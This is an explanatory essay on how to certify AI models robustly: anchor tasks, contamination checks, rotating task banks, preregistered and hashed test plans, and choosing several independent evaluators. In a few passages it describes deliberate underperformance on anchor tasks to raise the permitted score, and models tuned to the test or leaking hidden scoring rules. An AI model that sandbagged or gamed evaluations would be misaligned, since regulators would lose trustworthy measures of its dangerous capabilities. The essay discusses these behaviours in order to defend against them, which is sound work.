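AI evaluators can rerun last year's open-weight model, whereas an examination board cannot retest last year's students as they were. The model has not changed and cannot have trained on tasks written since. Old models can therefore link two tests that have no tasks in common, until the tasks become so hard that the old models fail nearly all of them.

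The rest of the test has to stay the same too. SWE-rebench tests models on recent problems from public software projects. In its January 2026 round, according to AI-Radar, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 51.7% of 48 new tasks, GPT-5.2 at medium effort 51.0% and GLM-5 42.1%. A month later, on 57 other tasks, the same three scored 65.3%, 64.4% and 62.8%, as AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench* reports. On the Rasch scale, the first two rose by about 0.55 and GLM-5 by 0.84. AI Productivity notes that the organisers had also removed an 80-step limit and some worked demonstrations from the harness, so nobody can now tell how much of the rise came from the new tasks and how much from the changes to the harness.

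Anchors are vulnerable because every model has to take them in every round, which exposes them more than any other task. Suppose the models that the certifier uses for the comparison have memorised some anchors and score 85% on them instead of 73%. The certifier would put their ability at 1.7. Since they still solve 62% of the new tasks, it would put the difficulty of those tasks at 1.2 and cut the pass mark to about 40%. On a test of dangerous capability, a developer would gain instead if its model deliberately failed anchors it could solve, because the new tasks would then look easier and the permitted score would go up.

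A leaked anchor can also give itself away by suddenly becoming easy. Von Davier and colleagues mention CUSUM, a method from industrial quality control, as a way to catch such changes. For each anchor, the evaluator keeps a running total

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + x_t - p_t - k),$$

where $x_t$ is 1 if model $t$ solves the anchor and 0 if not, $p_t$ is the chance predicted from that model's results on the other tasks, and $k$ is a small allowance for luck. Say the predicted chance is 38% each time and $k$ is 0.2. Every success adds 0.42, so five in a row take the total to 2.1. With the alarm set at 2, the fifth success triggers it. Five straight successes would happen by luck about 0.8% of the time, so an evaluator watching 100 such anchors should expect roughly one false alarm over any five models.

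Every anchor gets easier as models improve, so the prediction has to come from the model's other results. A leaked anchor gets easier by more than the rest. If all the anchors leak together, none stands out, and the sign is instead a model that does much better on the anchors than on the new tasks when the old open-weight models do not. Even then, there may be an innocent reason, such as a newly published method that solves one kind of task.

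A model's written reasoning can provide a more direct sign. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench, which tests how well agents work at a command line. The model stated hidden scoring rules that it had not received in 9 of 63 tasks, while its predecessor did so in one. An automated judge counted these cases, so some may be mistaken.

An evaluator that suspects an anchor can drop it and recalculate with the others. It can also use some of this year's new tasks as next year's anchors. This links each year's scores to the last, but every link adds its own error. If each link has a standard error of 0.07, the standard error over nine links is 0.21, and the pass mark may have drifted by several points.

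### AI tests that renew their tasks

Programming was a natural place to start because new, dated problems are regularly published online. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that LiveCodeBench continuously collects them from three contest sites, so an evaluator can test each model on problems newer than its training data. Wohnig and colleagues list LiveBench, which covers several subjects, as updated monthly, and note that it depends on one team's willingness to continue. SWE-bench-Live (2025) was also meant to be updated monthly, and grew from 1,319 to 1,565 tasks between May and June 2025.

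SWE-rebench began with small monthly sets but later moved to bigger batches. The March to May 2026 batch had 110 tasks, according to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard*. Bigger batches make scores more precise, but the tasks are somewhat less fresh. A score of 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points on 48 tasks and about 5 on 110.

MathArena, a platform for testing models on mathematics, has the strictest schedule of these. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes its ArXivMath test, which takes questions each month from newly posted research papers and drops them after three months. MathArena publishes its questions, so it relies on their being new rather than secret. To compare models that have not taken every edition, it uses a version of the Rasch model in which tasks also differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones.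 The estimates also use results from retired tests.

If contamination inflates scores, models should do worse on tasks that appeared after their training. Several teams have looked for such a drop, with mixed results.

The largest fall is in medicine. *LiveClin* (2026), a test built from published clinical cases, reports that GPT-5 scored up to 45.0% on cases from before its knowledge cutoff and nearly 10 points less on later ones. On *LiveMedBench* (2026), 32 of 38 models did worse on cases after their cutoff than on the whole set, though no model lost more than 4%. Both papers give a second explanation, that medical knowledge changes and a model's training data cannot include what doctors learned later. A health ministry would also want to detect outdated knowledge, but fixing it requires newer training data rather than a more secure test.

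*FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover published scientific findings, sorted its tasks by difficulty before comparing older with newer ones. Agents did not score consistently higher on the older tasks. With 40 tasks and wide margins of error, the comparison could have missed a moderate effect, but it is a good reason not to attribute every drop in scores to contamination.

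*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) compared models' scores on tasks from January 2025 with their scores on tasks from March and April. Only GPT-4.1's score clearly fell, from 31.1% to 26.7%. The published percentages are consistent with sets of 117 and 105 tasks, so the choice of tasks alone makes each score uncertain by about 4 points, and the fall may be due to chance.

They also found that all seven open models they compared scored lower on the new tasks than on SWE-bench Verified, the set that OpenAI later abandoned. Contamination of the older set could explain this, but so could harder new tasks. Comparing two versions of DeepSeek-V3 is more informative. The March 2025 version led the December version by 39.7% to 35.2% on Verified, but the two were level on the new tasks, at 21.3% and 21.9%. If the new tasks were merely harder, the Rasch model predicts that the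 newer version would have kept a lead of about 3.5 points. With a hundred or so tasks, the loss of that lead is only weak evidence of contamination.

Dekoninck and colleagues say that a model's scores on editions from before and after its release are almost always very consistent, which suggests that three months is short enough. Of the five models in their main comparison, four lost between 1 and 7 points on ArXivMath from September to October, which could mean the October questions were a little harder. The fifth, Kimi K3.1 Pro, fell from 64.2% to 45.7%. That larger drop deserves a closer look, but with about 50 questions in each edition, it has a standard error of nearly 10 points.

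### Retiring a share of the tasks each round

Replacing a whole test at once leaves no shared questions to serve as anchors for comparing old and new scores. PeerBench, the design by Wohnig and colleagues, would replace a fixed fraction of the questions in every round. If a quarter are replaced each time, oldest first, each question lasts four rounds. Consecutive rounds then share three-quarters of their questions, which can act as anchors. Rounds four apart share none, so a certifier could compare them only by linking scores through the rounds in between.

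The prototype does this continuously. It holds a fixed number of tests, and whenever a contributor adds one, the server retires another. At least three reviewers rate each test from −1 to 2, and its weight is

$$w = \max\left(0,\; 0.7\,q + 0.3\min(2, \rho/100)\right),$$

where $q$ is the average rating and $\rho$ is the contributor's reputation. The server retires tests of zero weight first and otherwise the oldest. A test rated −1 always has zero weight, however good its author's reputation. On retirement the platform publishes the test with the models' answers and the reviews, which lets outsiders look for mistakes that secrecy had hidden.

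Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge a conflict between scoring models immediately and comparing them fairly. Developers want a score as soon as a model is ready, but their previous model may already have been given some of the live tests. PeerBench therefore treats the first score as preliminary until all of those tests have been retired. Alternatively, every registered model could take the same unseen test on the same day, as in the proposed LLM Olympiad. This gives the fairest comparison between those models, but each session needs a new test, which makes scores from different days harder to compare. The PeerBench prototype prioritises immediate scores and would reserve some tests for joint sessions.

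PeerBench's scoring formula weights a model's results by the quality of each test but doesn't adjust for difficulty. A model tested when the tests are hard will therefore score lower than an equally good one tested a month later, when they are easier. To prevent this, a certifier would have to align scores between rounds, as Wohnig and colleagues recommend.

### New tasks or variants of old ones

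Writing tasks from scratch is expensive, so evaluators may prefer to alter existing ones. Software can produce hundreds of variants for almost nothing by changing the numbers in a mathematics problem or the file names in a programming task.

Variants of existing tasks are a good check for memorisation. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, changing the numbers lowered some models' scores. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reran an earlier test in which researchers had altered the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may be because the altered tasks are harder. Running both versions on a model that had certainly never seen the originals would test this.

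Variants of existing tasks are less good as replacements. *Transfer between the variants of quantitative items*, a study of GRE-type questions, found that 406 students did better on questions after seeing close variants of them in an earlier test. A developer that has logged one version of a task has therefore learned something about the others. When calculating effective bank size, certifiers should count 2,000 variants of 50 originals as far fewer than 2,000 tasks.

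Machines can also write new tasks if they have new material to work from. MathArena has a language model read recent papers and turn their results into questions, which a person then checks. One edition takes about $100 in model calls and a day of human review. *LiveClin* reports that a mix of AI and human authors was cheaper than human authors alone and produced harder questions. As evidence that machine-written questions measure the right thing, Dekoninck and colleagues report a correlation of 0.95 between ArXivMath and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, whose questions come from human experts. This is reassuring, though almost any two mathematics tests will correlate strongly across 28 models of very different strength.

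If the method for writing new questions is public, anyone can use it to produce training data. Dekoninck and colleagues ran their question-writing software on older papers, collected almost 6,000 questions and trained a small model on answers to them. The model improved by 2.8 points on ArXivMath and by 10.6 points on a true-or-false version of MathArena's test of false claims. No test questions had leaked, and the model improved on new questions, so this isn't overfitting in the strict sense. But a certifier interested in general mathematical reasoning would still need to find out how much that had improved. Tasks from several unrelated authors are harder to prepare for in this way.

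### What renewal costs

The computerised GRE cost about twice as much to run as the paper one, and ETS kept its question pools small to save money, according to an opinion piece in Education Week, *The Test No One Needs* (1995). AI evaluators are tempted to do the same. MathArena skipped July 2026 for lack of funds, even though each edition takes $100 and a day's work, plus the cost of running the models. Tests of biological or hacking skills have no free monthly supply of suitable problems, so specialists would have to write most of the tasks, and writing 400 a month would occupy many of them.

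Rushing also lowers quality. ArXivMath's August edition had 57 research mathematics questions. Reviewing all of them in a day leaves less than nine minutes for each, although software had already checked them against their sources.

SWE-rebench relies on automation even more. Badertdinov and colleagues started with about 450,000 proposed code changes and ended with 21,336 usable tasks, which no person had checked individually. They trained a language model to predict whether human experts would find a problem's description clear. It was right 79% of the time on 413 examples, while always giving the more common verdict would have been right 80% of the time. On whether the tests checked the right thing, the model was right 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always giving the more common verdict. Badertdinov and colleagues accept that some tasks may be impossible to solve from their descriptions.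 Such tasks lower every model's score on a leaderboard, and in a test of dangerous capability they would make a model look safer than it is.

Replacing tasks can also gradually change what a test measures. In August 2026 MathArena made its questions harder by favouring recently solved open problems, let models use computing tools, and replaced its answer-checking software with a language model. All three changes are sensible, but August scores are no longer directly comparable with June scores.

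Anchors cannot fully fix this, because they correct for differences in difficulty, not content. The Rasch model assumes that a more able AI model is more likely to succeed on every task. GPT-6.1 Sol comes first overall on MathArena, but it scored 35.8% against 47.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 on the test that requires proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The Lean test has only 53 questions, so chance may explain part of the gap. If the reversal is real, no single ability score can describe both models, and a bank that gradually added more Lean problems would favour Opus even with perfect anchors. The certifier therefore has to specify which skills the bank covers and in what proportions. When it changes either, it should run the old and new versions on the same models before using the new one for certification decisions.

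## What should be fixed before testing begins?

Even with fresh hidden tasks, evaluators make many decisions about how to run a test. If they decide after seeing the first results, they can pick whatever gives the answer they want. With a pre-committed protocol, they decide beforehand, which researchers in medicine and psychology call preregistration. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers this best practice for AI evaluation. In its guidance, the network asks evaluators to approve the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they start work on the model.

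Most published results leave out at least one basic setting that others would need to repeat the test, such as the prompt format or the amount of randomness in the model's answers. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and found such omissions in 96.5% of them. Readers therefore can't tell exactly what the tester did, or whether the tester planned it in advance.

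### Eight decisions that can change a result

Suppose a regulator is about to test a model from Halden, the fictional developer, on 200 hacking tasks. If the model solves 40% or more, Halden must add expensive protections before release, so it wants a low score. The protocol's writer has to settle eight things, because Halden could exploit any left open.

The protocol should identify the exact version of the model. One product name can cover several versions, and Halden could submit an early one that it had not finished training on code. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a template that calls for the full version identifier. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026), software checked the identifier returned with every answer and stopped the run if it was wrong. This catches accidental switches,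 but the company serving the model supplies the identifier and could falsify it. A result should apply only to the version tested. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, want evaluators to reassess a model whenever its developer deploys an update.

The harness should be fixed next. Otherwise Halden could ask for one in which the model cannot run code, or ask to keep the safeguards that make it refuse hacking requests. The safeguards should be on if the regulator wants to know what ordinary customers can do with the model, and off if it wants to know what a thief could do with the weights.

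Elicitation effort is probably the easiest to abuse, because too little can look like ordinary thrift. The UK institute's cyber test showed how much the budget alone can change a score. The protocol should therefore set a token budget for each task, a minimum number of hours for improving prompts and tools, and a rule for when to stop.

The number of attempts at each task can matter even more. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task each time it tries, its chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts is

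$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.97.$$

A model's score on the same tasks could be 30% or 97%, depending on whether it must solve each task on the first attempt or can try several times. For hacking, the higher figure is often more relevant, because a real attacker can try again. A certifier also has to limit how many versions of the model a developer may submit, for the statistical reasons given earlier.

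Scoring and exclusion rules can decide the outcome by themselves. Suppose Halden's model solves 70 of the 200 tasks, fails 90 and refuses to attempt 40. If refusals count as failures, the model scores 35% and Halden avoids the protections. If refusals are excluded, the model scores 70 out of 160, or 44%, and Halden has to add the protections. People could defend either rule, so the evaluator should choose one before knowing which helps Halden. The evaluator should also decide in advance how to treat crashed runs and whether a human or an AI will mark the answers.

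Whoever sets the threshold should also decide whether it applies to the measured score or to the top of the score's margin of error. A score of 35% on 200 tasks has a 95% margin of error of about 6.6 points, so the model's true score could plausibly be as high as 41.6%. Halden avoids the protections if the threshold applies to the measured score, but not if it applies to the top of the margin.

The protocol must also specify who will publish what, and by when. If Halden could block publication, it could commission several tests and release only the most flattering results. Kalkar and colleagues would let a company respond to findings but not suppress important ones.

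Finally, the protocol should state the consequence of every possible result, including an inconclusive one. If the release can go ahead after an inconclusive test, Halden gains by withholding records or disrupting the test. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid finding. A regulator could then refuse the certificate until Halden supplied the missing evidence.

Each of these choices multiplies the number of ways to run a test. Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency for an arbitrary number to pull a person's estimate towards it. The experiment crossed nine models with three system prompts, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers, which makes 2,430 combinations. On a scale where people usually score between 0.3 and 0.6, the results ranged from below 0 to above 1. A researcher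 could have picked combinations to show a strong effect, no effect or the reverse. Some of that spread reflects real differences between the models. A certifier with only one model to test could not exploit those differences, but it would still have 270 combinations to choose from.

### How a hash shows that nobody changed the plan

The simplest way to commit to a plan is to publish it, but a sealed test has to stay secret. An evaluator can commit to a file without showing it to anyone by using a hash, the kind of fingerprint that secure enclaves use to identify their software. The widely used function SHA-256 produces a hash of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

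An evaluator could use it like this:

1. Put the plan and tasks in a file, and add a long random number.
2. Before receiving the model, publish the file's hash in a public registry whose entries the evaluator cannot alter.
3. Run the test.
4. Release the file, or show it to a trusted reviewer, who computes the hash again and compares it with the published one.

The random number stops people from working out the contents of a short file by hashing every possibility. An answer key for ten questions with four options each has only $4^{10}$, or about a million, possible versions. Without the random number, a laptop could hash them all in seconds and find the one that matched. An evaluator with a rotating task bank could hash each task with its own random number, then release retired tasks for checking while keeping the others secret.

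Zhang used hashes in a study of whether models can work out the laws of invented worlds, such as one where a steady push gives a steady speed instead of acceleration. Before testing models on each world, Zhang put the predictions, prompts, pass criteria and scoring scripts in a file and wrote its hash at the top. Software recalculated the hash whenever anyone submitted a change. If Zhang later found a mistake, the rule was to leave the old plan unchanged, issue a new version and flag the difference in the results.

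The plan also fixed when a human would check the marking. Two AI judges marked every answer, and if they disagreed on more than 25% of the answers, a human would review every disagreement before Zhang released the results. Without such a rule, a researcher could ask for human review only when they disliked the AI judges' marks.

Zhang overstates the lock's protection in writing that it was meant to make quiet changes to the criteria "impossible rather than merely discouraged". Someone could edit the file, replace the hash at the top, and still pass the automatic check. The edit would appear in the project's change history, but the project's owner can usually rewrite that too, so outsiders need their own copy of the original hash.

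A properly published hash proves only that the file existed by a certain date and has not changed since. The evaluator might have run the test in secret beforehand. It might also have committed to ten plans and revealed only the one that suited the results, although a registry that lists every entry under its owner's name would expose this. Checking that the evaluator followed the plan requires the test logs. A hash also cannot show that the developer never saw the tasks, or that the plan was any good. For example, Zhang's two judges were versions of Claude and GPT, and two of the three models tested were too. If a judge favours models from its own family, fixing the plan in advance does not remove that bias.

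### What registration changed in medicine

Medicine has much more experience with public commitments. The US registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and in 2005 a group of leading medical journals began publishing only trials that had been registered before they started. To register a trial, researchers must name its primary outcome, the main result for judging the treatment.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

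The later trials also suggest how registration could have made this difference. In 12 of the 25, researchers found a significant benefit on a measure of heart health other than the primary outcome. If they had been free to choose the primary outcome afterwards, at least 48% of the trials could have reported a success, not far below the old rate.

But registration may not be the only cause. All of the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin found that placebo comparisons were about equally common in both periods, which rules out a change in their use as the explanation. They accept that ordinary heart care had improved, making it harder for a new treatment to add any benefit, and that the institute had become more involved in designing trials.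 They say they cannot show causation.

Another reason for caution is that, according to their tables, 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, when the registry opened, so researchers can't have registered them there at the start. Registering a trial partway through still limits what researchers can claim at the end, but it is a weaker commitment than registering before the first patient enrols.

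A 2009 study of new cancer drugs, *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials*, found no such effect. Registered trials favoured the new drug as often as unregistered ones, even after the researchers allowed for trial size and industry funding. One explanation they suggest is that sponsors were quicker to register the trials they expected to go well.

Researchers also often depart from what they registered. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined 70 articles that had checked primary outcomes in 6,314 studies, nearly all medical. It estimates that 29% to 37% of studies had at least one discrepancy in a primary outcome, and 50% to 75% had at least one in a secondary outcome. Some of these changes were probably legitimate and openly explained, but many of the articles did not record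 whether researchers had disclosed them.

*Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer* found that 23 of 101 trials had switched a primary outcome, and none of the 23 publications mentioned it. Researchers don't always switch to get a better result, though. Only 6 of the 16 switches that the reviewers could assess favoured a significant finding. Prieto, Ucci and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, cite a larger study in which 54 of 82 switches did. They also describe a trial that researchers reanalysed using eight definitions of bleeding. The p-value, a measure of how surprising a result would be if the treatment did nothing, ranged from below 0.001 to 0.89, so the trial could have shown a clear effect or none, depending on the definition.

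Registries record plans but don't enforce them, and journals have done little to enforce them either. Only one of the 89 articles in the 2023 review involved an attempt at correction, in which a team wrote to journals about 58 trials with switched outcomes. An AI certifier can do more than a journal's readers, because it can compare the report with the plan before deciding and refuse a certificate if the differences are unexplained.

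### Registering a test for a model that does not exist yet

Registration works best before the data exist. Once a company has released a language model, a researcher can try hundreds of prompts in an afternoon, find one that gives the desired answer and then "preregister" it. Vaccaro would ask researchers to disclose all their trial runs, but admits that dishonest researchers can lie about them.

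*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers develop a method on existing models, register it along with rules for which future models qualify, and run it on the first qualifying model released afterwards. Because that model is not yet public when the method is registered, nobody outside the company that makes it can have tuned the method to it.

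The team tried this on two questions with known answers. In the first, models judged whether AI had written each of 100 reviews of scientific papers. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so AI had written none of them. In the second, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories in about half the pairs. The team counted a setup as a successful "hack" if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

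The team used 11 setups, which differed in wording, examples, randomness and whether the model saw the items one at a time or in batches. They ran these setups on 14 existing models, registered the plan on March 25, 2026, and then ran the setups on six newer models. Across the series, 17 of 23 hacks on the reviews failed on the next model, as did 32 of 44 on the diaries. The registered test used Grok 4.20, which came out six days after registration, and 6 of 7 hacks failed on it.

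The low bar for a hack makes these figures look better than they are. A model that chose between the two days at random would reach 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time, so some of the diary hacks were probably luck. In the published results, hacks carried over to the next model 27% of the time, only slightly more often than the 24% of all valid combinations of model and setup that reached the bar. A dishonest researcher would therefore have gained almost nothing by choosing a setup that had worked before. The protocol is meant to achieve this, but the result is weak evidence about whether it would stop a strong hack.

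On the reviews, 12% of all combinations reached the bar, while 26% of hacks carried over. Picking a successful setup did help there, which suggests some setups mislead multiple models. The protocol reduces this kind of gaming but does not eliminate it.

Waiting for the next model had little downside. When Thomas and colleagues added a real effect to the diary data, a test on the next model detected it about as reliably as a repeat test on the same model. The average wait for a new release was 14.5 days.

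A certifier can't choose which model comes next, because it has to test the one the developer wants to release. But it can follow the same order by trying its method on older models and registering the plan before it gets access to the new one. This prevents the certifier from adjusting the test to get a particular result, but the developer may have had the model for months and can still prepare for anything the plan reveals.

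### What if the plan does not suit the model?

If setups that work on one model often fail on the next, honest evaluators also have a problem, because prompts and tools they perfected on last year's models may get poor results from a new one. On a test of dangerous capability, a rigid plan could then make the new model look harmless, and the developer would have no reason to challenge the result.

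The evaluator should commit to a procedure for finding good settings rather than to the settings themselves. For Halden's model, it could promise 150 hours of expert work on 140 of the 200 tasks, with a list of things the experts may change. When the time ran out, the evaluator would freeze the harness and run the other 60 tasks for the official score. This final run is a confirmatory test, meaning one whose method and interpretation the evaluator fixed in advance. Scoring 60 tasks instead of 200 raises the standard error from 3.4 points to about 6, so the evaluator might want to write more tasks.

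Vaccaro's template also allows plans with stages, as long as the researcher writes the rules for moving between them beforehand. For example, the plan could give the model 500 more tokens of context if its accuracy in a pilot is below 20%, and switch to harder questions from a reserve set if it is above 90%. An evaluator could likewise list in advance the faults that it will repair even during the official run, such as a broken tool or instructions that the software cut short. On a hacking test, it could add that repairs may raise the score but never lower it, so that nobody can use a repair to undo the model's successes.

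The plan will still miss some abilities that nobody thought of. To find these, the evaluator can set aside time for exploratory testing, in which experts try whatever looks promising. Kalkar and colleagues want reports to keep these findings separate from those of the planned tests. This matters because people who try enough approaches will eventually see something striking by chance.

On a dangerous-capability test, an exploratory success deserves more weight than an exploratory failure. If an expert gets the model to break into a well-defended server, and can do it again, the model has that ability, however many other approaches failed. But if the expert fails, a better approach might still have worked. A reasonable rule would let exploratory findings delay or block a certificate but not count towards granting one. To be fair to Halden, the plan should also limit how long the exploration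 lasts and specify what follows a worrying discovery, for example a second pre-committed test within a month.

Evaluators will sometimes find a mistake in the plan, and following the plan anyway could produce a result they know is wrong. They should be able to correct the mistake openly. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that evaluators document and justify every change, and that a separate oversight body review any change to the decision criteria.

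### What car makers did with a published test

The other main objection is that developers can prepare for a procedure they have read, as car makers did with European emissions tests. For years before 2017, regulators measured emissions in a laboratory where every car followed the same table of speeds for just under 20 minutes. Manufacturers knew these speeds and could design cars to do well at them. They also exploited loose rules about how to prepare a car for testing, for example by pumping up the tyres or taping over gaps in the bodywork. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that in 2001 new cars emitted about 9% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the official test, and that by the mid-2010s they emitted about 40% more.

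Volkswagen went further and broke the law with software that recognised tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. On the road, some of its diesel cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found excess emissions by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment attached to the exhaust. In September 2015 US regulators accused the company of cheating, and it admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

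The European Union introduced emission limits for road tests in September 2017. The published rules set those limits, the length of the drive, the mix of town, country and motorway driving, and the range of temperatures. But manufacturers cannot know the exact sequence of speeds in advance, because it depends on the route, the traffic and the driver. At first, though, cars could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, and the road limits did not cover carbon dioxide, so they could not close the gap in fuel use.

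Keeping the rules secret would not have solved the problem. The West Virginia measurements were so damaging because the legal limit was public and everyone could see that the cars exceeded it. If regulators had kept the limit secret, outsiders could not have shown that a car broke it, and regulators could have quietly relaxed it for a favoured company.

For an AI test, this means publishing the rules but hiding the tasks. Halden should know which hacking skills the test covers and in what proportions, how the evaluator will score the answers, what the threshold is, and what happens if the model scores above or below it. If Halden cannot see the tasks, its best way to prepare should be to make the model less capable of hacking in general, which is what the regulator wants.

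A few settings may also need to stay hidden until the test is over. If Halden knew that the budget was exactly 10 million tokens per task, it could train the model to solve most tasks only after using more than that. The evaluator could instead announce a range of 10 to 100 million tokens, choose a figure within it, and publish a hash of that figure combined with a long random number. After the test, it would reveal the figure and the random number so that anyone could check that it had not changed the budget.

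## Why use several evaluators, and who should choose and pay them?

An extra evaluator of an AI model adds most if it tests the model differently from the others. A second laboratory running the official emissions test would also have passed Volkswagen's diesel cars, but a different test, on ordinary roads, exposed them. The evaluator must also be free to report what it finds, which depends on who chose it, who pays it and who controls its access to the model.

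### How much three evaluators can miss

Suppose an evaluator misses a serious fault 30% of the time. If three such evaluators make their mistakes independently, the chance that all of them miss it is $0.3^3$, or 2.7%.

Evaluators who share tasks, harnesses and marking methods tend to miss the same things. Let $s$ be the share of faults that their common methods cannot reveal to anyone, and $q$ the chance that an evaluator overlooks one of the others. Then the chance that $k$ evaluators all miss a fault is

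$$s + (1-s)\,q^k.$$

The table keeps each evaluator's own miss rate at 30% and changes only how much of it comes from shared methods.

| Faults that shared methods cannot reveal | One evaluator misses | Two both miss | Three all miss | Ten all miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 9% | 2.7% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 30% | 14.4% | 11.0% | 10.0% |
| 25% | 30% | 25.3% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

In the bottom row, adding a second evaluator helps a little, and adding eight more hardly helps at all. These percentages are invented, but a certifier could estimate real ones by planting known faults in a model and recording which evaluators found each fault.

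Hiring evaluators with different specialties covers more ground, but each area may still get only one check. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that Apollo Research mainly tests for deception, Transluce concentrates on models' internal workings and SecureBio assesses biological risks. A certifier that hired all three would still need a second biology evaluator, with its own tasks, to make a missed biological risk less likely.

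The number of organisations named on a report can also overstate how many ran the models. The International Network has published three joint testing exercises among its ten members. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the published record and found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the 2025 exercise on AI agents. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks and tools on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model.

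Kenya's work made the test broader, since a model that refuses to help with a scam in English may not refuse in Kiswahili. But it could not reveal a mistake in how the leading institutes ran the models, because that would have required someone else to run them again. Adan and colleagues note that the record does not establish whether Kenya could have repeated the evaluation by itself.

### What to do when evaluators disagree

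Using more evaluators also increases false alarms. If each one wrongly fails a sound model 5% of the time, and any single failure blocks approval, three independent evaluators will block a sound model about 14% of the time ($1 - 0.95^3$). Other rules reduce the false alarms but let more faulty models through.

| Rule | Faulty models approved | Sound models rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A single evaluator decides | 30% | 5% |
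| Any one of three can block approval | 2.7% | 14.3% |
| Two of three must fail the model to block it | 21.6% | 0.7% |
| All three must fail the model to block it | 65.7% | 0.01% |

A majority vote sounds fair, but for triple the cost it catches only slightly more faulty models than one evaluator would.

A fourth evaluator could reassess any model that at least one of the first three fails, and give the final verdict. If the fourth is no better than the others, this is worse than hiring only one evaluator. It approves about 32% of faulty models, because a model passes whenever the fourth misses the fault, even if the first three all found it.

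The second review should examine the finding rather than re-evaluate the whole model. The evaluator that failed the model would hand over its evidence, such as the log of a successful break-in, and a reviewer would try to reproduce the result. If reviewers confirm 95% of real faults and dismiss 80% of false alarms, the certifier will approve 7.6% of faulty models and reject 2.9% of sound ones. Kalkar and colleagues propose sending disputed findings to a panel of other licensed evaluators that the developer has no part in choosing.

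When evaluators report scores instead of verdicts on a dangerous-capability test, averaging the scores is usually a mistake. If one evaluator gets Halden's model to solve 45% of the hacking tasks and two others get 30%, the first probably drew out more of the model's ability, and a real attacker might do as well. The certifier should start from the highest score but allow for luck, because the highest of three equally good and independent measurements overstates the true score by an average of about 0.85 standard errors, or roughly 3 points on Halden's 200 tasks.

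A disagreement between Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, became public in November 2026. METR had reviewed the section on models that automate AI research in Anthropic's August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But METR, unlike Anthropic, considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR could publish its view, but it had no power to change the company's finding. A certifier would have to say beforehand who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold.

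### Shopping for a lenient evaluator

A developer that chooses its own evaluators can undo the benefit of having several. It could take a faulty model to three of them and show the certifier only a favourable report. If each evaluator independently has a 70% chance of catching the fault, the chance that at least one misses it is $1 - 0.7^3$, or 65.7%, the same as if the certifier rejected a model only when all three failed it. The pre-committed protocol described earlier would expose this selective reporting if every assessment had to be registered before it began.

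But a developer that knows which evaluator is lenient can hire only that one, and then there is nothing for registration to expose. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and if one agency didn't give a top rating, the bank could go to another. Agencies that wanted repeat business had a reason to be generous, and they gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages.

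AI developers control access to their models as well as money. Evaluators need a developer's permission to test its next model, so even those who take no payment may avoid findings that could lead the developer to refuse. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes this as implicit pressure, which is hard to prove because the developer may never have to say anything.

### What happened when Gujarat assigned auditors at random

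The best evidence on how to prevent shopping comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many of them to have private auditors measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test another system on 473 factories over two years. About half the factories kept the old arrangement. For the others, the experiment made these changes:

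- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Other technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements soon afterwards.
- In the second year, part of an auditor's pay depended on how well the original readings matched the repeat ones.

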